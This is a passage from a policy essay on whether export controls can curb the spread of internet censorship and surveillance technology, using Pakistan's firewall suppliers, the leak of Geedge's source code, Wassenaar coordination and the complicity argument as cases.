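An export control imposed in 2023 would have come too late to stop the Sandvine and Niagara hardware, which was already in Pakistan. An earlier control, in 2018, would have had to cover equipment with many ordinary uses. Inkstick reports that Niagara told Amnesty it often did not know its end customers and sold mainly to the financial, healthcare and energy markets.

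Geedge still needed the Thales component, at least as it had designed its product. The component is software that disables a customer's system when the customer's subscription ends. Amnesty says that Geedge's machines will not run without it. Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client but denied that Geedge's software depended on the Thales product, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025).

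Both accounts could be partly right. A system that checks for a valid licence may not start without one, but the company that wrote the system can remove the check or replace it with its own. Withdrawing the Thales software might have disrupted Geedge's sales for a while, but it probably would not have ended them.

Geedge had already replaced other foreign parts. It reportedly built its first systems on HP and Dell servers, then moved to Chinese hardware in response to sanctions. For the system in Kazakhstan, it used 1,708 network appliances that the Taiwanese company ADLINK supplied in 2019 and 2020, according to Hioe (2026). These appliances might have been a better target than the servers, because Geedge bought many units of one specialised product from one company. But Taiwan would have had to impose the control, or the United States would have had to show that its own rules covered the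 appliances.

The Geedge leak may make substitution easier because it includes source code for the company's main firewall. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines that code. Researchers can use the code to find ways around the censorship, but another company or government could also study it to build a similar system. Export controls can do little about that because the files are public.

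### Can governments act together?

An American control has little effect on the German, Japanese or Israeli companies that could take over a contract, unless their products contain enough American technology. The usual way to close this gap is to add the product to the Wassenaar lists, but every member, including Russia, has to agree. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* says members normally add items only once a year and can take up to three years to agree on one. Russia itself uses face recognition against protesters, so it would have little reason to support controlling it. Under Wassenaar's founding document, the arrangement also will not be directed against any state or group of states.

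In December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative to coordinate outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In March 2023, the initiative produced a voluntary code of conduct, which the United States and 24 other governments endorsed. They promised to consider human rights when licensing dual-use exports, share information about risks and encourage companies to check their customers.

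The code has no list of products and no penalty for a member that ignores it. It does not require one member to refuse a sale that another has refused, so a barred buyer can try a supplier in another country. BIS acted alone when it proposed its face recognition controls in 2024.

Smaller groups of countries have achieved more when they wanted to protect a military or technological lead. Some Wassenaar members now coordinate without Russia, an approach CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one". In 2023, after reportedly reaching an agreement with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines under their own laws. In late 2025 the EU added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to its common list without waiting for a formal Wassenaar decision.

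These controls had an advantage because very few companies make the products they covered. But Beraja and colleagues found surveillance AI exporters in 36 countries. Even if all of these countries except China jointly refused a sale, the buyer could still go to China.

Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which the Netherlands used for its chipmaking controls, also lets member states control unlisted products because of "human rights considerations". But member states have fewer ways to restrict a named buyer. CSIS found that the EU has no equivalent of the Entity List and has to use sanctions instead, while Japan's list covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. If BIS listed the city police, a Japanese company could therefore still sell them products that American rules don't cover.

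### Is it still worth refusing the sale?

Defenders of export controls often answer that a control can be worthwhile even if it does not stop the purchase. The buyer may have to wait longer, pay more or accept a worse product. A government may also reasonably refuse to let its companies take part in repression, whatever other sellers do.

If governments tend to buy surveillance systems in years of unrest, a six-month delay in getting one might give a protest movement time to succeed. But Pakistan could keep using Sandvine's equipment while Geedge prepared a replacement, so it may never have gone without a firewall. A delay is more likely to help when the government is buying its first system.

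There is little sign that switching suppliers is expensive. Media reports put the initial funding for Pakistan's new firewall at five billion rupees, or about $18 million, which is less than 10 cents per resident. In the trade data, the median surveillance contract was worth $22.5 million for Chinese suppliers and $21.5 million for suppliers from other countries. However, the economists knew the value of only about 5% of deals and could not tell how much equipment each buyer received.

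Pakistan's experience is also evidence against the argument that replacements are of lower quality. Its first firewall blocked websites but was not good enough to search the internet for content the authorities considered immoral, as intended. Geedge's replacement could do much more. A buyer that needs to run large language models would lose more by switching from Nvidia's H200 to Huawei's Ascend chips, because the H200 still has better software, faster connections between chips and lower energy use.

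Refusing to sell would probably have had more practical effect in the 2000s, when China still needed American help to build such systems. Chinese companies now sell them abroad, so a Western refusal today hinders most police forces much less.

The complicity argument does not depend on any of these effects. The philosopher Bernard Williams described an unemployed chemist offered work on chemical and biological weapons. If the chemist refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. Williams thought that this did not settle the question, because people have a particular responsibility for what they do themselves. A government could likewise argue that it is responsible for the sales it licenses, even if another supplier would make them.

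This is a good reason to refuse an order when the seller knows what the buyer will do, but a much weaker reason to restrict a general-purpose chip, since most of the people who lose access have done nothing wrong. Refusing a new order also cannot fully undo an earlier sale, as Sandvine's reused hardware shows.

There is no public evidence that Sandvine restrained Pakistan much in the five years before the company left, although in principle it could have threatened to withdraw support if Pakistan misused the firewall. This weakens the objection that a Western supplier can at least restrain its customer, while a Chinese replacement will not. Western companies are not always more open about such work, either. Of the 20 companies that Amnesty International contacted about its findings, only Niagara and Sandvine's successor, AppLogic, answered its questions.

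Pakistan also still relies on Western technology for phone surveillance. Its Lawful Intercept Management System lets the authorities monitor the calls, messages and locations of more than four million people at once. The German company Utimaco supplies the software, and the monitoring centres come from Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Executives from the French company formerly called Amesys, which had sold surveillance technology to Libya, later bought Datafusion.

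Trade records show shipments for the system from 2014 to 2024. The German government has refused to tell parliament whether it licensed the exports. If the shipments stopped, Pakistan might well find a Chinese replacement, but nobody has tested that.
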